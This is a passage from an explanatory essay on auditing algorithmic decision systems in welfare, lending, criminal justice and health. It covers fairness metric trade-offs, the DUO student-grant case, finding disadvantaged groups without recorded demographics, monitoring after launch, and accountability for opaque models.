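| Flagged claims without an error | 80 | 40 |

In both groups, 60% of flags are right and the model catches 60% of the errors, so it is fair on those two measures. But it flags 80 of the 800 correct claims in group A, or 10%, and 40 of the 900 in group B, or 4.4%. A claimant with a correct claim in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to face a check as one in group B.

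A better model of the same kind would not necessarily fix this, because the rates depend on one another:

f = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

Here f is the share of correct claims that the model flags, s is the share of errors it catches, p is the share of claims with an error, and v is the share of flags that are right. If the two groups have the same s and v but different p, f must also differ between them, unless every flag is right or the model catches no errors. The auditor therefore has to decide which rate matters most, preferably before seeing the results. For a system that stops payments, there is a strong case for choosing f, because it measures the harm to people who did nothing wrong.

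The DUO audits used a simpler measure, the share of each group that the rule classed as high-risk, regardless of who was entitled to a grant. The model in the table would also fail this test, since it classes 20% of one group as high-risk and 10% of the other. The measure suits European law on indirect discrimination, under which a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

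Comparing a model's results across groups does not require an explanation of the model. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly because a simple formula it fitted to the scores gave weight to race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, since race is correlated with age and criminal history. This objection does not affect ProPublica's other finding, that Black defendants who were not arrested again had received high scores about twice as often as white defendants who were not.

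The auditor can also run the same file twice with one detail changed, but this would not have exposed the DUO rule, because the rule had no field for migration background.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

Many offices do not know their claimants' ethnicity, and privacy law restricts collecting it. Holstege and colleagues tested a method that searches for badly treated groups without needing them defined in advance. It starts with all students in one cluster, splits it in two by their characteristics, and then repeatedly splits whichever cluster has the most varied results. The researchers formed the clusters on one part of the data and tested the differences on another, to avoid mistaking chance for bias.

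In data on almost 300,000 students from 2014 and 2019, the method found a cluster of mostly vocational students who lived near their parents. This matched the groups that the first audit had found to be at a disadvantage. But type of education and distance from parents were two of the rule's three criteria, so the method had largely rediscovered the rule. Only the statistics office's figures showed that these students more often had a non-European background. The method could help more with an opaque model, whose criteria nobody can look up.

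### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes an audit in January may fail by June, so the office has to keep checking whether its flags are right. Suppose 60% of flags were right in the audit and staff now check 100 flags a month. By chance alone, the monthly figure will typically differ from 60% by about 5 points. A month with 57 correct flags is therefore no sign that the model has got worse, but a month with 45 is a good reason to stop and investigate.

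The office also has to check a random sample of unflagged claims, because counting flags does not reveal the errors that the model misses. In the example, 80 of the 800 unflagged claims in group A contain an error, so a sample of 100 would turn up about 10. A lender has a harder problem, because it does not see whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it has to lend to some of them, which costs money.

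Some results also arrive late, so a lender making five-year loans may discover a distortion long after it has retrained or replaced the model. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Holstege and colleagues note that auditors often struggle to get data and that audit reports do not always have to be public.

### What a test of results misses

An audit covers only the groups that somebody thought to compare. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and a yes-or-no field for disability make 120 combinations. A sample of 12,000 claims contains an average of 100 per combination, and far fewer for the rarest. These are too few to detect a small gap in outcomes.

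The groups a model needs to be tested on may not be on any standard list. In Ibrahim and Hudson's imagined sepsis case, somebody would have had to think of testing the model on patients who take beta-blockers. If the model were readable, a doctor who saw how many points it gave for a fast heart rate would probably think of patients whose medicine slows the heart, and could ask for that test before anyone was harmed.

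An outcome test's results also hold only for the conditions of the test. A new benefit rule, a different scanner or a recession can change the mistakes a model makes, and monitoring detects the change only after it has harmed some people.

Distorted labels are the most serious gap, because an audit that relies on them will seem to go well. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness would have passed a test against cost. ProPublica's comparison has a related weakness because it counted arrests, not crimes. If police arrest one group less readily, more of its members will wrongly appear not to have reoffended. An auditor needs at least one measure of the outcome that is independent of the people and the system under test, such as blood tests or a full check of randomly chosen claims.

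### Whether people face the same standard

Human decision-makers are opaque as well. Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarises a 2019 argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that people apply a double standard by demanding more explanation from machines than humans sometimes give. An official who refuses a claim can't observe what happened in her brain, and the reason she gives may be one she thought of afterwards. If society accepts her decision anyway, it seems inconsistent to reject a more accurate model for being opaque.

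The argument is right that nobody should compare a model with a perfectly self-aware official. An office can also rerun a model's decision but not a person's, which is a problem for defenders of human judgement.

A human decision-maker can be questioned, which is useful even if her first answer is not the whole truth. If she says she refused a claim because a payslip was missing, she is committed to that reason. If the claimant then produces the payslip, she must change the decision or give another reason, which a supervisor can compare with her decisions in similar cases. A language model can also answer questions, but its answer does not constrain its output in the next case.

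The other difference is that a single model repeats the same error across all the cases it handles. Suppose 100 officials each handle 100 claims from one group. Half of them wrongly refuse 10 claims each, and the other half wrongly approve 10 each. Those decisions are unfair, but the group still gets as many approvals as it should. If one model handles all 10,000 claims and wrongly refuses 10 in every 100, the group loses 1,000 approvals. Similarly, an applicant refused by a suspicious loan officer can try another bank, but that won't help if both banks buy the same score.

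Officials can share a prejudice too, as the Dutch benefits case suggests, so their errors do not always cancel out. Once somebody finds the error in a model, one correction fixes it for everyone. The fact that a model repeats its errors is therefore a reason to test it more thoroughly than any single official, before and after launch, but not in itself a reason to demand a fuller explanation of each output.

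### Which answer suits which need

An office needs outcome tests to find errors that affect a whole group. The DUO rule shows that everyone who reads a rule can miss such an error, even when the rule has only three readable criteria. A readable model is better for finding a mistake in one person's file, such as someone else's arrest, and for identifying groups to test.

To contest a decision, a person needs something about her own case that she can dispute. A readable model shows her the facts it used and the points for each, while an overall error rate, however good, contains nothing she can correct. If the model has to stay opaque because the task involves images or free text, she needs an official to re-examine the evidence without relying on the score. Outcome tests help her mainly if she alleges discrimination, which the DUO students could not have proved from a single file.

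Responsibility requires a named person who made a choice and can defend it. If an office uses a points table, somebody approved the 37 points for a missing payslip and can explain or change them. Nobody chose the individual weights in an opaque model, but somebody chose what it should predict, which groups to test, how many false alarms to accept and whether to keep using it after seeing the test results. An office can hold people to account for an opaque system if it records who made those choices. Without a readable model or a record of tests, the caseworker has to answer for a score that no one has checked.
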